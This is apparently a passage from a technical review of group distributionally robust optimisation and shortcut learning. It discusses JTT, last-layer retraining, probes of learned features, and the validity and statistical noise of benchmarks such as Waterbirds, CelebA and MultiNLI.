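They also proposed a larger uncertainty set. Group DRO allows any mixture of the group distributions $P_g$. Jo and colleagues also let each $P_g$ change, as long as no example moves further than $\varepsilon_g$ in the network's internal representation $z(x)$. In practice, they minimise an upper bound on the resulting worst-case loss:

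$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g \, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[\max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon_g} \ell(\theta; z', y)\right]$$

The algorithm moves each example by at most $\varepsilon_g = \varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ in the direction that raises the loss most, then updates the group weights and the network as group DRO does. Examples in smaller groups can therefore move further. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size also scales with $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, but it only adds a constant to each group's loss, whereas this method requires correct predictions in a region around each example.

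| Dataset | Group DRO, original test | Group DRO, shifted group | Larger set, shifted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 94.1 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

The original Waterbirds figure uses corrected labels for three species that the dataset wrongly counts as waterbirds. With the uncorrected labels, the figure is 90.6%, which would make the shift look like an improvement.

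Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by almost 30 points, while its average accuracy hardly changed. Some of the drop may be because hair colour is harder to judge in the photographs with glasses. But the change also created a new shortcut, because all the men with glasses in the training data now had dark hair. No mixture of the four groups contains a blond man with glasses. The larger uncertainty set recovered 12 of the lost points. It protects against small changes in every direction and uses no information about which change will occur.

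### Inferring the groups automatically

Several methods try to find the groups without group labels on the training data. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model for a short time, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. If the first model relies on a shortcut, its errors should mostly be examples where the shortcut fails. Other methods cluster the examples, or split the data so that the relation between a model's predictions and the label differs as much as possible between the parts. These methods save labelling work and can pick up a shortcut that nobody has named. In Jo and colleagues' comparison on the original Waterbirds, four methods without training group labels reached between 83.8% and 89.0%, against 62.6% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO.

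Methods that rely on a first model's errors, such as JTT, work less well when there are several shortcuts, because those errors depend on which shortcut the first model has learned so far. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports results for JTT on UrbanCars with different training times for the first model.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
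| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 37.6 |
| JTT, first model trained for 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

With one more epoch, JTT reduced the other shortcut instead and widened the gap for the one it had previously reduced. After 40 to 60 epochs, the results were close to those of ERM.

Training time therefore matters, and developers usually choose it using group labels in the validation data. In their X-ray experiment, Alloula and colleagues measured how often the model ranked a random patient with the disease above one without it. JTT scored 0.791 when they chose its settings using groups based on the shortcut and the label, but 0.734 when they chose them without groups, slightly below ERM's 0.740. JTT doesn't need group labels for training, but someone still has to know which groups to check when choosing its settings.

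Inferred groups, like groups drawn by hand, help only if some mixture of them weakens the shortcut. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the tweets into eight clusters by meaning, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 34.3% for ERM. If a shortcut never fails in the training data, no method can find exceptions to it there.

Even unlimited data would not remove the need for outside information because, as Alavi notes, two causal models can produce exactly the same training distribution but differ in which feature will remain reliable. Alavi's method gets this information from pretrained vision and language models, using them to describe how a classifier's mistakes differ from its confident correct predictions and to propose candidate shortcuts. On UrbanCars, it correctly identified both shortcuts, the background and the object. Worst-group accuracy then reached 94.1% with the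 benchmark's own tools for swapping backgrounds and objects, but only 72.0% with automatically generated edits, below the 80.5% that group DRO achieved with group labels.

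## What the trained networks represent

Accuracy measures only whether a network's answers are correct. A network may classify waterbirds on land correctly because it does not represent the background, or because it represents the background but gives it no weight. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the network's internal features.

### Last-layer retraining

An image classifier such as ResNet50 has two parts. Many layers turn a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$, the network's features, and a final linear layer combines them into a score for each class. Last-layer retraining keeps the features fixed and replaces only the final layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed it as a cheap repair for networks trained with ERM:

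1. Train the network as usual and discard its final layer.
2. From held-out data with group labels, draw a random subset with equally many examples from every group.
3. Compute $e(x)$ for each example and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from these features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
4. Repeat this for ten subsets and use the average weights as the new final layer.

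In a balanced subset, the background carries no information about the label, so using it does not improve the fit. Worst-group accuracy after retraining therefore measures how well a linear classifier can predict the label from the features without using the background.

The idea came from an experiment on Waterbirds in which Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with ERM, then tested them on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background. When 95% of training backgrounds matched the bird, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey. When all of them matched, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the networks misled by backgrounds had learned to recognise birds almost as well.

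They also found that a network's score for a photograph is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird adds 2 to the score of the correct class, and the background adds 3 if it matches and subtracts 3 if it doesn't. The totals are 5 and −1, so the network misclassifies every bird on a mismatched background. If the features stay the same but the final layer gives the background a tenth of its former weight, the totals become 2.3 and 1.7, and the network classifies both kinds of photograph correctly.

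Retraining can't recover a feature that the network never learned. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% before retraining. Retraining gave high accuracy if the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images, retraining came close to the best achievable accuracy even for cars and trucks.

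### ERM and group DRO after retraining

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used retraining to compare the features that different training methods produce. They tested ERM, group DRO, reweighting by class size and reweighting by group size. Their six datasets were the three standard ones plus CivilComments, satellite images of land use grouped by world region, and chest X-rays. In the X-rays, the label is a collapsed lung and the shortcut is the chest drain used to treat it.

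The table shows worst-group accuracy for ERM and for group DRO with early stopping. For the X-rays, it shows how often the network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one, and there is no group DRO result because the training images have no group labels. (The Waterbirds figures follow the paper's main text, which differs from its appendix by 0.1 points.)

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, retrained | Group DRO, retrained |
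|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Satellite images | 31.4 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 68.8 | – | 71.6 | – |

Before retraining, group DRO scored 22 points higher than ERM on Waterbirds and 47 points higher on CelebA. After retraining, ERM scored slightly higher than group DRO on Waterbirds and less than two points lower on CelebA. Across all the datasets, no robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points.

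Retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on the satellite images, where the held-out data come from the same later years as the test data. Their final layers were already close to optimal. Group DRO networks trained without early stopping were much worse, at 68.5% on Waterbirds and 66.3% on CelebA, but retraining raised them to 88.2% and 90.4%. Long training had mostly damaged the final layer, and the core feature remained readable.

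Weight penalties also acted mainly on the final layer. On CelebA, ERM without a penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best setting, but the highest afterwards. The penalties in that experiment were at most 0.01, far weaker than those in Sagawa and colleagues' original experiments. However, Izmailov and colleagues included penalties as strong as Sagawa's in their search for the best group DRO settings, and the resulting features were hardly better than ERM's. The choice of pretrained network mattered more. ConvNeXt Large, a newer image network, reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ERM and retraining.

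Izmailov and colleagues concluded that group DRO succeeds largely by weighting features better in the final layer, not by learning better ones. This fits their results, but in their measurement a "core feature" is anything that predicts the label once the labelled shortcut no longer does. That includes any unlabelled shortcut, such as the bird's size in the frame.

The probe also needs enough examples from rare groups. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set has. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that choosing a method's settings becomes unreliable when the validation data has few minority examples. An automated tool for finding the groups also performed poorly when the imbalance was severe.

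The features may also be similar because all the networks started from the same pretrained features. Pretrained features that have never been fitted to Waterbirds already support high accuracy there, so neither method had much left to learn. MultiNLI is a better test because training on the task contributed a lot. Retraining gave only 37.4% on BERT's original features but 73.8% after ERM training. Even there, group DRO's features were less than one point better than ERM's. But pretraining still mattered, because a BERT network that started from random weights reached only 45.4% after the same training and retraining. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what group DRO would learn from scratch.

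### The shortcut remains in the features

The same method can measure how well the shortcut can be predicted from the features. Using features trained with ERM on Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues could predict the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, roughly as well as they could predict the type of bird. On MultiNLI, negation became easier to predict from BERT's features during training, with accuracy rising from 69.9% to 83.6%. But on CelebA, gender became harder to predict during training in many networks, so some of the information about gender must have come from pretraining, not from learning to classify hair.

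In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested whether group DRO removes the shortcut from the features. They trained ResNet18 networks on CelebA, froze the features and fitted new linear layers. One layer learned to predict hair colour from the original training data, in which few men are blond, and another learned to predict gender. Separately, they trained each whole network with ERM for another 30 epochs. They also tried group DRO with an added penalty on the difference between the average features of men and women with the same hair colour.

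| Measurement on CelebA | ERM | Group DRO | Group DRO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy, original final layer | 43.9 | 86.3 | 88.0 |
| Worst-group accuracy, new layer fitted to the original training data | 40.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 |
| Accuracy in predicting gender | 93.2 | 92.5 | 72.2 |
| Worst-group accuracy after 30 more epochs of ERM | 40.9 | 42.6 | 44.4 |

Group DRO doubled worst-group accuracy, but its features behaved almost exactly like ERM's. In the second row, a new layer that learned hair colour from skewed data did about as badly with Group DRO's features as with ERM's. This suggests that Group DRO had not made the gender signal much weaker, because the new layer would then probably have relied on gender less. The gender probe couldn't rule out a much weaker signal, because a probe could have scaled it up again.

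The penalty raised worst-group accuracy by less than two points but raised the new layer's accuracy by 23 points. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same benchmark score but very different features. Even with the penalty, further ERM training erased almost all of the gain.

Deng and colleagues stress that a successful gender probe does not show that the original classifier uses gender. Always guessing "woman" would be right for about 58% of the training photographs, so a probe accuracy of 92.5% is well above guessing, while 72.2% is much closer to it. Hair colour also helps to predict gender. The experiment covers one small architecture on one dataset, with three runs per method.

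Given these results, a network that doesn't use a shortcut may still have learned it. Meaning B requires a prediction to stay the same when only the shortcut changes. A network can satisfy this while computing gender accurately, as long as gender has no effect on its output. Finding gender in a network's features therefore doesn't show whether the network satisfies B. The difference between learning a shortcut and using it matters when a developer trains the network further or builds a new classifier on its features, because group DRO's protection may not carry over.

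### How a shortcut survives training

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tracked how small networks learned core and shortcut features from strings of +1s and −1s. In one task, the core feature was the product of ten entries and always equalled the label. The shortcut was the product of four other entries and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The networks learned the simpler shortcut first and the core feature later, mostly in separate neurons. The shortcut neurons remained after the networks had fully learned the core feature, even with regularisation. When the shortcut agreed with the label only about 60% of the time, it faded as training went on.

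A short calculation shows why a strong shortcut persists. Let the core feature contribute $\gamma_c$ to the score of the correct class. The shortcut adds $\gamma_s$ when it agrees with the label, which happens with probability $\lambda$, and subtracts $\gamma_s$ when it doesn't. The expected logistic loss is

$$L = \lambda \log\left(1 + e^{-\gamma_c - \gamma_s}\right) + (1-\lambda)\log\left(1 + e^{\gamma_s - \gamma_c}\right)$$

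If the network has not yet learned the core feature, $\gamma_c = 0$ and the best value of $\gamma_s$ is $\log(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, or 2.20 for $\lambda = 0.9$. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best $\gamma_s$ falls towards half that value, 1.10, so keeping the shortcut still lowers the loss slightly even when $\gamma_c$ is very large. Qiu and colleagues write that the best $\gamma_s$ goes to zero, but this does not follow from their formula.

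On balanced data, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the best $\gamma_s$ is zero for every $\gamma_c$. Qiu and colleagues found that last-layer retraining worked mainly by shrinking the weights on the shortcut neurons. Group DRO removes the benefit of the shortcut in a similar way when it weights the groups equally, although Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

Other work disputes that the problem lies mainly in the final layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data, layer by layer, and finds damage throughout the network. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while deep layers mostly lost core features. A new final layer can't restore features that earlier layers have lost. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls it a "tenuous" assumption that networks learn both core and shortcut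 features and only weight them wrongly in the final layer.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) linked worst-group accuracy to what the features encode. On digits with a strong shortcut, JTT had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, and its features carried much information about the class and little about the shortcut. This pattern did not hold in Deng and colleagues' CelebA experiment, where JTT reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy but a probe could predict gender, the shortcut, from its features with 93.4% accuracy, about the same as for ERM.

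### What retraining leaves behind

Even a final layer fitted to balanced data may not remove the shortcut's influence. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured that influence directly on images with a digit at the top and a car, truck or other object below. They replaced one half of an image with the same half of another image and recorded how far the network's output moved. If $E_{\text{core}}$ is the change from replacing the object and $E_{\text{shortcut}}$ the change from replacing the digit, the core feature's share of the effect is

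$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{shortcut}}}$$

The average share was 69.9% for ERM, 81.6% after last-layer retraining, and 95.6% for a network trained on images in which the digit was uninformative. Retraining therefore removed less than half of the digit's excess influence.

Chew and Wang attribute the rest to the step that averages each feature over the whole image, which mixes signals from the object and the digit. A linear layer can sometimes separate such mixtures. If one feature equals $c + s$ and another equals $c + 0.5s$, where $c$ is the core signal and $s$ is the shortcut, then twice the second minus the first is $c$. But if both features have independent noise of equal variance, the result has five times that variance, so keeping some of the shortcut may give a better fit. Replacing the plain average with a learned weighting of image locations raised the core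 feature's share to 95.2%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on the medical task of distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images showed a coloured patch on the skin, but no malignant image did. To create the missing group, they pasted patches into malignant validation and test images.

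| Group | ERM | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch by 21 points but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch by 17 points. In both classes, the retrained network did much better on images with a patch. A classifier that ignored patches should show no such difference, unless the lesions differed in difficulty. Perhaps the new layer learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since all the pasted patches in the validation data were on malignant lesions. Le and colleagues did not test this explanation.

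Le and colleagues looked at which parts of an image activated the neurons. Some neurons responded only to the lesion, and others only to the patch or the surroundings. A third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't. Retraining kept some of these mixed neurons, and in some images the patch still contributed to the prediction. They caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their results may not extend to other datasets.

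Neither study measured the influence of the shortcut in a group DRO network. Group DRO can adjust every layer, so it could in principle separate mixed features that retraining leaves unchanged. Deng and colleagues' results give little sign that it does so on CelebA.

### Attribution maps and ablation

Two recent studies examined group DRO networks with Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to a class score. In Park and colleagues' examples from Waterbirds, ERM relied on the background, while group DRO captured only part of the bird. Jo and colleagues found that group DRO often concentrated on a narrow region, sometimes near the bird's torso and sometimes in the background. In their CelebA test with glasses, Grad-CAM often highlighted the face or the glasses instead of the hair.

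These pictures suggest that group DRO does not reliably make a network use the whole core feature, but they are weak evidence about how often it fails. Jo and colleagues chose images that group DRO had misclassified and their own method had classified correctly. Park and colleagues were also presenting a rival method. A highlighted face is also ambiguous, because the network could be relying on gender or on something else about the face.

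Ablation means removing a feature from the network and measuring the effect on its predictions. Deng and colleagues deleted the component of each example's features that lay along the direction from the women's average to the men's. On CelebA, about 24% of the women in the training data are blond but only 2% of the men, so that direction also contains information about hair colour, and deleting it can damage this core feature. They also reported only the size of the difference between groups, not whether accuracy rose or fell, so the results can't show whether a network had been relying on gender.

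Ablation can give misleading results even when researchers isolate a feature correctly. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a network may carry the same information along several routes, so removing one can leave the output unchanged even though the network normally uses it. Inserting a signal can cause the opposite error. The survey describes a case in which an inserted signal changed a model's answer through a route that had been inactive before the experiment.

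## Whether the constructed benchmarks measure robustness

Nearly all the accuracy figures for group DRO so far are worst-group scores on constructed benchmarks. Such a score is evidence of robustness only if a method that does well on one benchmark also does well on other data with a similar shortcut. The score should also depend on what the network learned in training, not mainly on its pretraining or luck.

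### Benchmarks that disagree

SubpopBench is a software library that Yang, Zhang and colleagues released in 2023 to compare 22 training methods on datasets with unequal groups. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) calculated how strongly SubpopBench's published worst-group accuracies correlate between benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with those on CelebA, and negatively with those on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, water or dim light. The best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++.

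Scores close to the maximum, which would make a ranking arbitrary, don't explain why the benchmarks rank methods differently. The average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, and the methods differed about equally on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement within WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts.

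### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark for shortcut methods has to meet three requirements:

1. **ERM must fail.** A network trained with ERM should be much less accurate on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. **Methods must get different scores.** The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
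3. **Similar benchmarks must agree.** Two benchmarks that pose the same kind of problem should rank the methods alike, and the ranking should differ more as the problems differ.

They tested these requirements on SubpopBench's datasets and added two of their own as a check. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds in place of water and land, so it should be as valid as the original. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the supposed shortcut. A linear classifier on pretrained features predicted the continent no better than chance, so this shortcut should have almost no effect.

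### The statistic K

The third requirement needs a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. Researchers often use the mutual information between shortcut and label, which depends only on how often the two occur together. Replacing every background in Waterbirds with random noise would not change the mutual information between the background labels and the bird labels, although no network could then use the background.

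Bell and colleagues instead compare two networks on the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}$ are the inputs and correct labels in the worst group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained with ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same kind of network trained with a loss that weights each example by the inverse of its group's size. K is high when $M_{\text{RW}}$ gives the correct labels a much higher probability than $M_{\text{ERM}}$ does, which suggests that the shortcut was the main source of difficulty.

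Suppose the ERM network assigns a probability of 0.2 to the correct label for a typical waterbird on land, and the reweighted network assigns 0.8. The log of the ratio is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The reported K for Waterbirds is 1.32, which would mean a ratio of about 3.7 if the figure is an average per example. A K of zero means that reweighting made no difference to the worst group, and a negative K means that it made performance on that group worse.

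K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered the data. It rose when they strengthened the link between background and label or blurred the birds with noise, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Citybirds had the same K as Waterbirds. Replacing the reweighted network with a group DRO network hardly changed the results (the two versions had a correlation of 0.97). But K depends on correct group labels, and it detected the shortcut less well when the researchers flipped some of them at random.

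### Which benchmarks pass

For the third requirement, Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's correlation with every other benchmark against their difference in K. The last column of the table shows how fast the correlation falls as the difference grows. For Waterbirds, it falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K. A value near zero means that the benchmark correlates no more strongly with benchmarks of similar K than with the rest.

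| Benchmark | Label and shortcut | K | Spread of ERM across groups | Spread across methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour; gender | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | finding on a chest X-ray; race and gender | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | type of bird; water or land | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | type of bird; city or country | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
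| CivilComments | toxicity; mention of a group | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | digit; colour | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | animal or plant; continent | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | nine object classes; background | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | relation of two sentences; negation | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

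ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. SubpopBench has no background labels for it, so methods that need groups have to use the object classes instead. Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI fail only the third requirement. NICO++ counts as valid in this scheme even though it has the lowest K, −0.47. A low K suggests that the worst group is hard for reasons other than the labelled shortcut, which may be why success on Waterbirds is such a poor predictor of success on NICO++.

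The result for MultiNLI matters most for group DRO, because group DRO showed its clearest advantage over simpler methods on that dataset. The evidence against MultiNLI is weaker than it appears from the table. K depends on the type of network, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing a K from BERT, which they used for text, with one from ResNet50, which they used for images. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the table, so MultiNLI's result in the last column rests mostly on such comparisons. The reweighted network is also a questionable reference for this dataset, because upweighting failed on it in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments while group DRO succeeded. The correlation of 0.97 between the two versions of K is across all the benchmarks, so it doesn't rule out a difference on one of them.

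### Group DRO against resampling

A developer who picks the method with the best worst-group accuracy, averaged over all the benchmarks, would choose group DRO. Without the three invalid benchmarks, the developer would choose resampling, which Sagawa and colleagues called upweighting. Bell and colleagues checked which choice works better on nine test datasets, leaving each dataset out of the average when testing on it. One of the nine was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects, with regions of the world as the groups.

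| Test dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | +4.1 |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | +2.4 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | +2.2 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | +0.8 |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | +0.2 |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | +0.2 |
| CivilComments | 72.5 | 72.5 | −0.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | −1.3 |
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | −1.9 |

Resampling wins six of the nine comparisons, but three of those wins are by less than one point, and its average lead is only 0.7 points. If resampling and group DRO were equally good, resampling would still win at least six about a quarter of the time. The winner also changed partly because Bell and colleagues removed MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants, where group DRO had the highest score of all methods. The two methods seem about equally good on these datasets, and both are among the four that Bell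 and colleagues single out for high and consistent accuracy.

They also recommend a more specific rule, which is to calculate K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K and use the method that did best there. On five of eight datasets this did at least as well as both averages, with one tie. On MetaShift it scored 7.7 points lower than resampling. On Dollar Street it gave the best result, 59.3%, but K was low there. Bell and colleagues also question whether methods designed to counter shortcuts are the right remedy for poor accuracy on photographs from some regions.

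All three requirements concern the scores and rankings of methods. Meeting them doesn't show that a high-scoring network has learned the core feature, because two benchmarks with the same flaw would also agree with each other. Waterbirds and Citybirds, which have the highest agreement scores in the table, share both a type of shortcut and the same birds.

### What a pretrained network already knows

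Researchers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. Izmailov and colleagues took such a ResNet50 and fitted only a new final layer to group-balanced validation data, without training the features on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they fine-tuned the features on Waterbirds first. Group DRO reaches about 91% with the same architecture.

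Training on Waterbirds made almost no difference to a larger network, ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy was 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. Many of the species in Waterbirds are also classes in that version of ImageNet, so the network had already learned to recognise them. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features.

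The problem is less severe on CelebA, where the best untrained features reached 88.3% and the best trained ones 92.2%. It should also be less severe for satellite images and chest X-rays, which don't look much like ImageNet photographs.

The quality of the pretrained network can also affect comparisons between benchmarks. Izmailov and colleagues trained 40 networks with ERM on the satellite images and found that worst-group accuracy rose roughly linearly with average accuracy. On such a dataset, a better general-purpose network will look more robust even if it relies on the shortcut just as much. Of the 78 networks they trained on Waterbirds, many had a worst-group accuracy near 20% whatever their average accuracy. A benchmark like Waterbirds is therefore better at distinguishing networks that avoid the shortcut from those that are only more accurate on average.

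### Small groups and noisy scores

The worst group is usually the rarest one, so its accuracy often rests on few test examples. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison on CelebA, group DRO scored 88.9% with a standard error of 2.3 points, and upweighting scored 83.3% with a standard error of 2.8. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2.3^2 + 2.8^2} \approx 3.6.$$

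The 5.6-point lead is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. On MultiNLI, the scores were 77.7% and 64.8%, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.6 points. That 12.9-point lead is about six standard errors, far too large to be explained by sampling error.

The networks trained with group DRO and with upweighting classified the same test photographs, so their errors are not independent and a paired test would be more appropriate. Such a test uses only the photographs that exactly one network classified correctly. The standard errors on CelebA match a test group of about 180 blond men, which would mean that the group DRO network misclassified about 20 of them and the upweighting network about 30.

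If upweighting failed on all 20 of the photographs that group DRO got wrong, there are only 10 photographs on which just one network is right, and that network is always group DRO. Its lead is then $10/\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ standard errors. If the two networks never failed on the same photograph, there are 50 such photographs, with group DRO right on 30 and upweighting on 20, and the lead is $10/\sqrt{50} \approx 1.4$ standard errors. The same two accuracies can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many photographs both networks got wrong, which accuracy tables don't report.

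Even a paired test would account only for variation from the choice of test photographs. Retraining the same network with a different random seed adds more. Worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If four groups all have a true accuracy of 90% and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the lowest estimate will be about 88% on average. This bias is largest for methods that make the groups equally accurate.

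### Choosing settings with group labels

A method's score also depends on how researchers choose its settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method for unfamiliar environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. The paper introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three such rules. A careful implementation of ERM matched or beat the specialised algorithms across the datasets.

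For each method, SubpopBench tries 16 random combinations of settings, keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data and trains it with three random seeds. This rule is favourable to every method, and it depends on group labels in the validation data. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, having those labels raised worst-group accuracy by about 15 points for both ERM and group DRO.

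Differences in tuning can also make comparisons uneven. Izmailov and colleagues tuned group DRO for worst-group validation accuracy but did not tune ERM this way. This makes group DRO's advantage before last-layer retraining look larger, although it strengthens their conclusion that ERM's features are as good as group DRO's.

Scarce validation data would make the rule unreliable. Suppose the validation set has two rare groups with two examples each. A network that is right on half of the rare examples will classify all four correctly one time in sixteen. Among 16 such networks, the chance that at least one gets a perfect validation score is $1 - (15/16)^{16} \approx 64\%$. A network that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance of a perfect score, so using the rule may well mean choosing a worse network.

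### A test with scarce data

Delzer and Bender created such conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026. For four of their five datasets, they used only 800 training images and 200 validation images, but much larger test sets. Each of these four datasets had a symmetric version, with a rare group in each class, and an asymmetric version, with a rare group in only one class. A rare group consisted of the 2% of a class's images in which the shortcut was misleading, which came to 8 training images and 2 validation images.

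The datasets range from simple to medical:

- **Squares** consists of artificial images of a small red square. The label is whether the square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling** adds a watermark to each photograph, and its opacity is the shortcut.
- **CelebA Blond** keeps the usual label and shortcut, hair colour and gender.
- **Camelyon17** contains images of tissue with or without breast cancer. The shortcut is the colour cast, which differs between two hospitals.
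- **Follicles** contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, with size as a natural shortcut for maturity. It has 1,507 images in total, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

The table shows accuracy before and after group DRO with correct group labels. The average is over groups, so rare groups count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
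|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 51.1 | 61.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 68.1 | 77.1 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 51.3 | 56.3 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 42.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 39.4 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 43.0 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 53.9 | 55.3 | 72.6 |
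| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 81.0 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 79.2 |

Group DRO usually helped, but no result came near the 85–90% worst-group accuracy it reaches on the standard benchmarks. On CelebA Blond, its accuracy on the worst group was about half the usual figure for the same label and shortcut.

Scarce data are only one possible reason for group DRO's poor performance. To give every correction method the same starting point, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks already trained with ERM, which left little loss for it to reduce. The networks were also smaller than usual and started from random weights. Starting from random weights removes the benefit of ImageNet pretraining, but makes the task much harder with 800 images. The experiment therefore shows how poorly group DRO can work when it is applied after training and with few examples. It is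 weaker evidence of how group DRO would perform if used from the start of training.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop, most often achieved the highest average accuracy. It generates altered copies of the images and uses a teacher to check whether the correct label has changed. The teacher here was a network trained on balanced data, a source of information that group DRO did not have.

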